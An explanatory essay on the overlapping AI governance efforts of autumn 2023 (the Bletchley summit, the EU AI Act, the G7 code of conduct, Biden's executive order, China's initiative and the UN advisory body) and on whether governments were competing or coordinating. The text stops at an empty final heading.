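# The Bletchley Summit and the Parallel AI Governance Efforts of Autumn 2023

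## How six AI governance efforts came to meet in autumn 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. The summit focused on frontier AI, the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a non-binding statement on the risks of AI.

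Five other efforts to govern AI reached a milestone within a few weeks of the summit. President Xi Jinping of China announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched an advisory body on 26 October. On 30 October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, issued a code of conduct for AI developers, and President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. EU negotiators agreed the text of the AI Act, a binding law, on 8 December.

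The efforts began at different times from April 2021 onwards, and the EU and the G7 were both working towards the end of 2023 for reasons unconnected with Bletchley, so the timing was not the result of a single plan. Governments had the most freedom to choose the British and American dates.

### After ChatGPT

The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Guterres (2023) pointed out in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that it reached 100 million users in two months, whereas printed books took more than fifty years to become widely available across Europe. Some of the pressure for rules came from the industry. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that OpenAI's chief executive told US lawmakers in May 2023 that regulating AI was essential. Soon afterwards, dozens of experts warned that AI might endanger humanity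 much as pandemics or nuclear weapons could.

Guterres gave three reasons why governments would find the technology hard to control: the public already had powerful models, AI tools could cross borders almost without trace, and private companies were in the lead to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. The role of companies helps explain why several of the 2023 efforts addressed developers directly.

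### What the different instruments can do

The AI Act is a law that companies selling or using AI in the EU must comply with, and authorities can fine those that do not. An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but the president can act only within existing legal powers, and a successor can revoke the order. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, welcomed Biden's order but warned that "all executive orders are limited in what they can do" (Miller, 2023, *AI Orders and Summits and Forums, Oh My!*).

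A voluntary code is a list of practices that companies may promise to follow, and it carries no legal penalties of its own. In a declaration, governments state what they jointly believe or intend without taking on legal duties. Xi's initiative also imposed no legal duties, but a single government wrote it. An advisory body is a group of experts whose recommendations governments may ignore.

In 2023 people argued about how far voluntary promises could substitute for law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that such promises were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding regulation. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) agreed in *The AI Power Paradox*, although Suleyman's own company had just made some of these promises.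 They also criticized the EU's AI Act because it would apply in full only from 2026, by which time they expected AI models to have changed beyond recognition. In November 2023 the European Commission combined the two approaches by launching an AI Pact, under which, Eunews (2023) reported, companies could volunteer to start applying the Act's requirements before the legal deadline.

### The AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process

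The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. It wanted one set of rules for the whole EU market, stricter where an AI system could do more harm. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022. By the time the European Parliament settled its own, ChatGPT had shifted the debate towards general-purpose AI. In May 2023, Parliament's committees backed separate sets of rules for general-purpose AI and for foundation models like GPT, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The full Parliament approved its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IAPP's *European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*.

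Parliament, the Council and the Commission began trilogues, three-way negotiations over the text of a law, immediately after the vote. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note by the Spanish presidency, lists further sessions on 18 July and on 2 and 3 October. At the October session, the negotiators failed to agree on which AI systems to classify as high-risk. They met again on 24 October and set the next round for 6 December.

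The EU was negotiating its AI Act against two deadlines. Spain held the Council's rotating presidency until the end of December and had repeatedly said it would get full agreement by then, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). Europe would then elect a new Parliament in June 2024. In IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* (2023), Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, explained that after 6 December, translators and the lawyers who check legal language would run out of time before the last votes. He put the chance of finishing before the elections at 50-50. The EU would very probably have kept the same dates without the Bletchley summit.

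The Hiroshima AI Process also had its deadline before anyone announced a summit. Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, and at Hiroshima on 20 May the G7 leaders told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) and to hold its discussions by the end of the year (G7, 2023). They accepted that members' policy instruments might differ. In practice, the EU was writing a statute while Britain preferred a looser, voluntary approach. The leaders wanted "interoperability", which roughly means national rules that differ in form but work together.

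On 7 September 2023, digital ministers from the G7 (2023) promised a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. They offered ten possible principles for it and said that each jurisdiction could apply them through law, voluntary commitments or a mixture. They set no date for the code, but aimed to complete a wider policy framework, covering everyone who builds or uses AI, by the end of the year. *Hiroshima AI Process*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's (CAIDP) record of the G7's work, shows that the leaders issued the code on 30 October and the ministers issued their statement on the framework on 1 December. The year-end target explains why the G7 finished in 2023, but not why the code came out two days before Bletchley.

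### London and Washington

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June, the day he met Biden at the White House. In its press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the UK government promised that the two leaders would take "a coordinated approach". At the summit, countries, companies and researchers were to agree on safety measures to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI. The government gave the date only as "this autumn".

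Sunak also wanted to raise Britain's standing. Officials ranked the country third in AI, behind the United States and China, and presented leaving the EU as a chance to act faster. On the Washington trip, according to Verdict's *UK to host world summit on AI*, Sunak had to fend off questions about why a country as big as the United States would listen to a "mid-sized" one. Britain responded partly by linking the summit to work elsewhere. The release mentioned the G7, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and a UN Security Council meeting on AI that Britain would convene in July.

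On 21 July, Biden's administration followed with voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included testing models before release, protecting unreleased models from theft and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Officials meant the commitments as a stopgap. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) noted that they would last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" took effect. The administration was already preparing an executive order but gave no date for it.

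The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) says that officials had consulted 20 other governments, not including China's, and wanted the commitments to support both the G7 process and the British summit. The ten principles that G7 ministers listed on 7 September suggest that this worked. Each of the eight American commitments has a close counterpart among them, in places almost word for word. Both texts ask for "insider threat safeguards" and for public reports on a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The G7 list adds risk management plans and technical standards. Washington and the G7 were therefore aligning the substance of their texts at least seven weeks before Bletchley, whether or not they later coordinated the dates.

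### The United Nations and China

Britain held the presidency of the Security Council in July, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the Council's first meeting on AI on the 18th. Secretary-General Guterres told the meeting that AI required a universal approach and that the UN was the ideal place for one. He welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. As a first step, he promised an advisory board that would report on the options by the end of 2023. The board was launched in late October, about two months before that deadline, and Guterres now asked it only for preliminary recommendations. These would feed into the United Nations Summit of the Future, already scheduled for September 2024.

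At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, supported a central role for the UN. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the technological development of others. Zhang did not name the United States but almost certainly meant it. The ambassador also asked for developing countries to have equal access to AI and a larger say in decisions.

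Xi took up the theme five weeks later in Johannesburg, at the summit of the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). Xi (2023), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, said that the five countries had agreed to launch a study group on AI soon, and called for governance frameworks and standards "with broad-based consensus". In a separate passage on global governance, Xi condemned exclusive groups that present their own rules as international norms. This criticism could be read as applying to the Hiroshima AI Process, though it need not be. China faced no deadline of its own. Xi made his October announcement at the opening of the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme.

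### Chips and an invitation

On 17 October, the day before that announcement, the Biden administration tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China. *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), a comment published by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, connects the two events because Xi's initiative opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", apparently referring to American policy. The new controls could plausibly explain the initiative's wording, but they are a less convincing explanation for its timing, because Zhang and Xi had been making similar complaints since the summer and governments seldom draft a global initiative overnight.

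The controls also complicated Sunak's guest list. In June he had spoken of working with allies and "likeminded" countries, but the government then invited China. Liz Truss, his predecessor, wrote to urge that the invitation be withdrawn, arguing that Britain should work with its allies and not with states that sought to subvert freedom and democracy. Sunak replied that no serious AI strategy was possible without "at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

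Supporters and opponents of inviting China could both point to official policy. The government's foreign-policy review called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and ministers had earlier kept the Chinese company Huawei out of Britain's 5G network. But the review also left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations". Chatham House favoured the invitation because China was a leading AI power with detailed regulations of its own. It added that Chinese attendance would help Britain as host, since several G7 leaders were going to stay away. China accepted, but as late as 30 October the institute thought it might still withdraw, particularly after the new US chip controls.

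### Events from 18 October to 8 December 2023

Sources differ by a day on the date of the final agreement on the EU's AI Act. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by Estrella Dura, a Spanish member of the European Parliament, gives 8 December, after 36 hours of negotiation, while the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives 9 December. Digital Watch's *Spanish EU Presidency concludes AI Act technical work ahead of December 'trilogue'* and Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* describe the member states' preparations in the preceding weeks.

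| Date (2023) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 October | Xi announces the Global AI Governance Initiative | Chatham House |
| 24 October | Fourth trilogue on the AI Act | Council of the EU |
| 26 October | Guterres launches the UN advisory body | United Nations |
| 30 October | G7 leaders issue guiding principles and the code of conduct | CAIDP |
| 30 October | Biden signs the US executive order | Miller |
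| 1 November | Vice President Kamala Harris announces a US AI Safety Institute | Miller |
| 1–2 November | Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit | Miller |
| 16 November | The European Commission launches the voluntary AI Pact | Eunews |
| November | France, Germany and Italy agree a joint position on foundation models | Digital Watch |
| 1 December | G7 digital ministers issue their statement on the Hiroshima AI Process | CAIDP |
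| 1 December | EU member states approve a revised negotiating mandate | Agence Europe |
| 6 December | G7 leaders issue a further statement | CAIDP |
| 6 December | Fifth trilogue on the AI Act opens | Agence Europe |
| 8 December | Negotiators reach provisional agreement on the AI Act | Estrella Dura |

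## The announcements of 18 to 30 October 2023

China, the UN, the G7 and the United States made announcements in the two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Only the US executive order led to binding duties for AI developers, though the G7's voluntary code describes in some detail what a careful developer would do.

### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the initiative on 18 October. Five days later, Zhang (2023) sent the full text to Guterres in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. Zhang filed it under five agenda items, including those on cybercrime, information security and the treaty banning biological weapons. The UN dated the document 30 October, the same day as the G7 code and Biden's order.

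The initiative fills less than two pages and contains eleven proposals. Under the proposal on sovereignty, anyone who provides AI products to other countries should "strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". A government could invoke this against foreign interference in its elections or, equally, against a foreign chatbot that discussed subjects the government censors at home.

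Another proposal is that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. China therefore wants countries to share knowledge and release AI technologies on open-source terms, and it opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back. It also objects to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", the wording that Chatham House linked to the American chip controls. It wants developing countries to receive help and have a larger say in decisions. These were probably the most attractive parts of the text for governments with no large AI companies in their countries.

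China's initiative offers less on safety. It calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different treatment for different tiers and categories of AI. It also asks developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". But it does not define the risk levels or specify who would do the testing, so a country could meet the proposal with a strict licensing regime or by letting companies assess themselves. China also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible with military AI, which the G7 code does not cover.

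China prefers the UN as the venue and supports discussions there on setting up an international institution to govern AI. This commits China to talks but doesn't specify what the institution would do. The initiative also favours decisions by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". If an institution worked that way, any large member could probably block a rule it disliked.

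*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), issued on the day of Xi's speech, gives a shorter list of "core components". The list includes risk-based testing, the UN institution, help for developing countries and the criticism of exclusive groups, but omits the proposal on sovereignty and the complaint about supply chains. The omissions may only reflect a lack of space, but they make the summary sound milder than the text Zhang sent to the UN.

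### The UN advisory body

On 26 October, in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, Guterres asked his new advisory body for recommendations on the international governance of AI, on a shared understanding of the risks, and on ways to use AI to speed up progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year.

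Guterres intended the recommendations to inform the negotiations on a Global Digital Compact, a proposed UN agreement on digital technology, during preparations for the Summit of the Future. He also asked the experts to consider how to link the AI governance initiatives already under way, so he was at least presenting the body as a partner to them.

Guterres focused on different dangers from the ones Britain had chosen for its summit. He talked about disinformation, bias, surveillance and fraud, and declined to go into "a host of doomsday scenarios". He also worried that a handful of companies and countries held most of the expertise, which could widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

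Sources give different totals for the body's membership, partly because the UN's plans changed. The UN's *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* describes a group of up to 32 experts. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* reports that the body ended up with 39 members from 33 countries, whom the UN selected from more than 2,000 nominations and convened for 12 months. The UN's launch-day list, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), also has 39 names, including Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's envoy on technology.

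The members included executives from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Sony, and serving officials from countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and Singapore. Two Chinese professors and the director of an AI centre at a Moscow university also joined. Some members took part in the other debates of that autumn. Carme Artigas was Spain's secretary of state for AI while Spain led the member states' side of the AI Act talks, and Ian Bremmer had co-written *The AI Power Paradox*. All served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their governments or employers to anything.

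At the launch, someone asked Gill how the experts could keep up when governance lagged so far behind the technology. Gill replied that the members brought together the latest expertise on how technology affects societies, economies and politics, and he called the body a "first step", according to UN News' *New UN Advisory Body aims to harness AI for the common good*. Guterres gave the advisory body no power to inspect models or demand information from companies.

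### The G7 code of conduct

The last stage of work on the G7 code was quick. Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, visited Kyoto on 8 and 9 October for a UN forum on internet governance, where she and a Japanese minister opened a public consultation on the code. The G7 planned to finish the code by the end of the year, according to EU Reporter's *Vice-President Jourová in Japan to attend the 18th Internet Governance Forum* (2023). Jourová told Reuters on 9 October that the code still needed work, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU and Japan see converging thinking on generative AI* (2023). The G7 leaders issued it three weeks later.

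The *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2023) gives the date as 30 October, Japan time. That day ended in Japan at 11 a.m. Washington time, so the code probably came out a few hours before Biden signed his order. In the statement, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to the code and said they looked forward to the British summit.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* covers "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI, but sets no threshold for "most advanced". Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call this definition tentative and think the G7 probably kept it flexible to adapt to future advances. Because the definition is flexible, a company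 near the boundary cannot tell whether the code is meant for it.

The code lists eleven actions, and the first two are about finding and reducing dangers. Developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before release, and should use both their own staff and independent outsiders. One recommended method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system on purpose to find its flaws. The risks to look for include:

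- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy
- a chain reaction that could harm "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community".

After release, developers should keep watching for misuse and new weaknesses. The G7 suggests offering prizes to outsiders who report problems.

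Actions three and four deal with disclosure. Developers should publish a transparency report for each significant new release, with details of the safety evaluations and the results of red-teaming. They should also share information with other companies, researchers and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. The G7 qualified much of this with "as appropriate" and added that reporting should protect intellectual property. A company could easily use these qualifications to justify withholding an embarrassing result from the authorities.

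The next three actions are fairly concrete. Companies should adopt and disclose policies for managing risk and train their staff to follow them. They should protect their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, from hackers and their own employees. Where technically feasible, they should also mark AI-generated content, for example with a watermark that identifies the model but not necessarily the user.

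Actions eight to eleven are looser, and many large AI companies could have claimed to be doing most of what they ask already. The G7 asks developers to prioritize safety research and to work on problems such as climate change, health and education. It also asks them to contribute to international technical standards, manage the quality of their training data, and respect privacy and copyright.

The code is voluntary, and when the G7 published it there was no list of companies that had agreed to follow it, as Sifted's *G7 countries agree voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) noted. It also allows that "different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions", which let the EU carry on with its law while Japan preferred flexible guidelines. The members probably would not all have agreed to the code without this provision.

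Jourová had described a code of conduct as a bridge until regulation was in place, according to a Reuters report on the South African news site TechCentral. The text supports her description, since the G7 asks companies to follow the actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) similarly presents the code as an international complement to the AI Act. Jourová's description fitted the EU better than some other members because only the EU had nearly finished a comprehensive law.

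The G7 left open how anyone would check whether companies kept their commitments. The governments "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, but in the next sentence they encourage companies to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop". The weaker wording may reflect an unresolved disagreement or hurried drafting. The report of Jourová's interview with Reuters does not settle which, because it gives no details of what still needed work. *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, an OECD paper, explains that the G7 later asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring adoption.

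CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), a paper from a Washington think tank that the Japanese government funded, praised the G7's work but judged the eleven actions too vague for developers to sign up to or carry out without more detail. This seems right for the later actions but a little harsh on the first seven. A developer can tell whether it has commissioned an outside test or published a red-teaming result, though it is harder to tell how much testing would be enough.

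### The US executive order

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's order, runs to 36 pages in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Much of it covers how federal agencies should handle AI in areas such as employment, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, usually with a deadline for each task. Its most direct effect on AI developers is a duty to report to the government.

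That duty covers "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models that have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Adding safeguards for users does not exempt a model.

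The president told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, would have to tell the government about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to improve safety.

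The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The order does not expressly require companies to run those tests.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order's stated aim is to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". An executive order needs an existing legal power, which the act supplied, but the act also tied the duty to national security. Nover (2023) wrote in *Everybody wants to regulate AI* that the administration was demanding the data "under the guise of" protecting national and economic security,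 which suggests some scepticism about the justification.

Since nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, the order used computing power as a provisional test. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other conditions, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Eight billion people each doing one calculation a second would need about 400 million years to perform 10²⁶.

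The order separately required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly that size would reach the model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. Training runs fall short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so at 40% of that speed it would take about 29 days.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, which the same cluster could perform in about 17 minutes. Biden's advisers presumably set this threshold a thousand times lower because a small, specialized model might still help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

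Such a threshold is easy to apply because a company can calculate its computing needs in advance. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a company that found a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model without exceeding the threshold. The order partly addressed this problem by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the conditions regularly.

In the order, Biden also used a separate law on economic emergencies to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The order did not name China, but a Chinese company renting American computers would have been an obvious case.

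In the section on international policy, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", Biden asked the State Department to lead work on an international framework for AI and to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those American companies had made in July. The G7 code, issued the same day, already did much of this. Other departments were to draw up a plan for promoting global technical standards, guided by NIST's framework for managing AI risks, and to work with allies on protecting critical infrastructure. Biden excluded military and intelligence matters from the diplomatic and standards work.

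This section of the order refers repeatedly to "allies and partners" and does not name a forum such as the G7 or the UN. Elsewhere in the order, though, Biden promised to promote AI safety with other countries, "including our competitors". That left room for talks with China, but on terms quite different from Xi's, since Washington wanted to lead the work and start from American standards.

The American and G7 texts influenced each other. The G7 had drawn on the July commitments, as Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) also noted. American officials told the think tank CSIS that the G7's work had helped them with their own rules, and CSIS lists the executive order among the results of that work. Officials have reason to be polite about a process they took part in, so this is modest evidence that the G7 influenced any particular clause.

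### Who tests a powerful model, and who sees the results?

| Text | Who must test before release? | Who sees the results? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | Left open | Left open |
| UN advisory body | Nobody, as the body can only make recommendations | Nobody |
| G7 code | Nobody, but developers should test and also use outside testers | The public, and authorities "as appropriate" |
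| US executive order | Nobody expressly, but developers must report relevant results | The US government |

Suppose an American company trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the spring of 2024, before NIST's guidance was due. It would have had to give the government the results of any test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would have had nothing to report if it ran no such test. In the short run, this gave a company worried about the results a slight reason not to test. The G7 code countered that incentive, because a company that had committed to it would be expected to test for this risk and publish what it found.

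Biden also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan its own tools and test facilities for judging whether AI could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, but he did not require companies to hand over their models for this testing.

A company training a similar model on its own computers in Europe or China would not have had to report to the US government. The American reporting duty also did not provide for sharing results with other governments, so British or Japanese officials would have needed the cooperation of the company or the US government to see unpublished tests. None of the four texts gave any authority the power to stop the release if the tests went badly.

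## The summit and how observers read the rush of initiatives

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Governments agreed a joint statement, and some made a plan with companies to test AI models. Britain also commissioned a scientific report. But many journalists were at least as interested in what the United States was doing in London, 50 miles away, and whether it was supporting or upstaging Britain.

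### What came out of Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether people misuse it or lose control of it. It expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also lists more familiar problems, including bias, privacy and deceptive content, and calls all of them "critically important".

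The Bletchley Declaration did not create a new institution. It refers four times to working through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives", which let each government keep its preferred venue. The governments also wrote twice that policies may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", which probably made the text easier for China to sign, since Xi's initiative had asked for respect for such differences.

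The declaration does not name the G7 code, which was two days old. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) is more specific. It reports that participants expected the G7 code to become a baseline for leading developers and welcomed the UN advisory body. Some also described their domestic rules, including the US executive order and the EU's AI Act, and China's initiative came up as an example of other work. Britain wrote the summary alone, so it is better evidence of how the host wanted the efforts to fit together than of what the other participants thought.

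On the second day, a smaller group agreed on the testing plan. The group consisted of the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the EU, along with developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the French company Mistral. Under the terms set out in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release, for risks to national security, public safety and society. Governments also planned to share the results, when safe, with other countries where a model would be used. The US executive order had not provided for such sharing.

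The plan is heavily qualified, however. Governments would invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and nobody gained the power to block a release. In *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, Perrigo (2023) pointed out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models in June. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, or say whether governments would receive the models' weights or could only send the models questions, as an ordinary customer does. This omission was important because testers who have the weights can examine a model much more thoroughly.

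The scientific report had wider support. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead a review of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Every country at the summit welcomed the project and would be represented on its advisory panel.

South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Participants left several bolder ideas for those meetings, such as making developers prove a model is safe before deploying it and letting governments test models early in training.

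### Harris in London

The American plans were known in advance. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* (2023), issued by Vice President Harris's office on 26 October, announced that she would give "a major policy speech" in London on 1 November and attend the summit the next day. She gave the speech at the US Embassy early in the afternoon, while delegates were in session at Bletchley.

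Harris accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity, but she argued that governments should deal with the "full spectrum" of risks, including harms that people were already suffering. She asked whether AI was not also an existential threat to an old man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, or to a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs. She also intended American domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy", according to the White House's *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

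Harris announced that thirty countries had joined an American declaration on the military use of AI and that ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million to AI work in the public interest. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute. Sunak had announced a British one six days earlier, calling it "the world's first AI Safety Institute" (*UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*).

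The American institute would belong to NIST and would develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). It would also provide places for researchers to run tests. The British institute grew out of an existing government taskforce and would instead concentrate on testing new models itself. Its first goal was to be ready for the models companies would release in 2024.

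Two sources told Reuters that Harris had also invited some research groups to a closed-door event at the embassy that Wednesday (MacAskill and Coulter, 2023, *US Vice President Harris calls for action on 'full spectrum' of AI*). Guests who accepted might have to leave Bletchley early. Sachin Dev Duggal, the founder of the London company Builder.ai, called this "a huge issue" that undermined the summit's focus. A source in Britain's technology department was more relaxed about the American announcements but added: "We would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early." The report does not show how many people left early.

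### The case that governments were competing

"The US definitely cut across the summit," said Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Menon thought the timing of the American announcements was insensitive because Sunak was trying to show that Britain was in the lead. Bloomberg also reported that Harris spoke away from the conference to get more press attention, and that Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the summit that countries had to solve global problems together but that "we will compete as nations".

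Menon was judging the effect of the American announcements, while the White House's own statements are evidence of what the Americans intended. About half an hour before the speech, Harris's office told reporters in a background note that she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and argue that American domestic policy was a model for the world. Bilbassy-Charters (2023) reproduced the note in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. Harris repeated the point to reporters at Bletchley the next day, describing the executive order as a model for other nations, and praised Sunak for bringing everyone together (American Presidency Project, *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*, 2023).

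Harris's aides told Eugene Daniels and Vincent Manancourt of Politico much the same, saying that one of her aims was to tell other countries, including Britain, to treat the American approach as a blueprint. Their article, reprinted in the Tech Oversight Project's *FLASHBACK* (2024), opens with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss." Several officials said Harris had pressed colleagues to finish the executive order so that she could present it. This is the best available evidence that the White House timed the order partly for the summit, although the officials were anonymous and had an interest in making Harris look effective.

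It is therefore well documented that the White House wanted to lead and used the summit to do so. None of these officials said that it also wanted to diminish Sunak, and people who claim it did are inferring a motive from the timing.

Charles Mok made a broader version of the argument in The Diplomat's *Global Competition for AI Regulation, or a Framework for AI Diplomacy?* (2023). He wrote that the Biden administration "stole the thunder" of the summit by issuing the executive order two days before it. He also noted that the administration had already discussed its approach with 20 countries and the EU, most of which went on to sign the declaration, and concluded that the United States had made sure it would dominate the discussion. Mok's article isn't entirely independent evidence, because it borrows Politico's description of the speech as a "raw show of U.S. power". Mok was also fairly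 hopeful, and thought that a framework for AI diplomacy was taking shape, with China taking part.

Other observers explained the rush by domestic politics. Sunak's party was far behind in the polls, with an election due by January 2025. In Nover's *Did the US steal the UK's AI thunder?*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said that Sunak needed the summit "to project success at home". Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish member of the European Parliament, told Axios (2023) that politicians all wanted people at home to see that they were "on top of this". If Løkkegaard was right, governments could have crowded their announcements together without a common plan or any wish to embarrass Sunak.

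The argument about China relies more heavily on dates. Huang, in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, called it "striking" that Xi announced his initiative just before the British summit and the next stage of the G7's work, and thought that this helped China set the tone. Huang offers no evidence of how Chinese officials chose the date. A simpler explanation is that the Belt and Road Forum, held on the programme's tenth anniversary, was an obvious place for the announcement. Xi had personally announced all four of his "global initiatives" since 2021 at international conferences, as the political scientist Naoko Eto notes in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*.

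The evidence that China objected to the G7's work is better. Mok cites a commentary published in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, the day after Xi's announcement. It accused the G7 of dividing countries by their values and complained about a small technological circle, which Mok took to mean that the G7 was shutting China out of setting standards. Eto concluded that Xi's government "probably" sees making AI rules as a competition in itself. Her caution seems right, since the commentary shows hostility to the G7 but not how Chinese leaders regarded the British summit.

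### The case that they were coordinating

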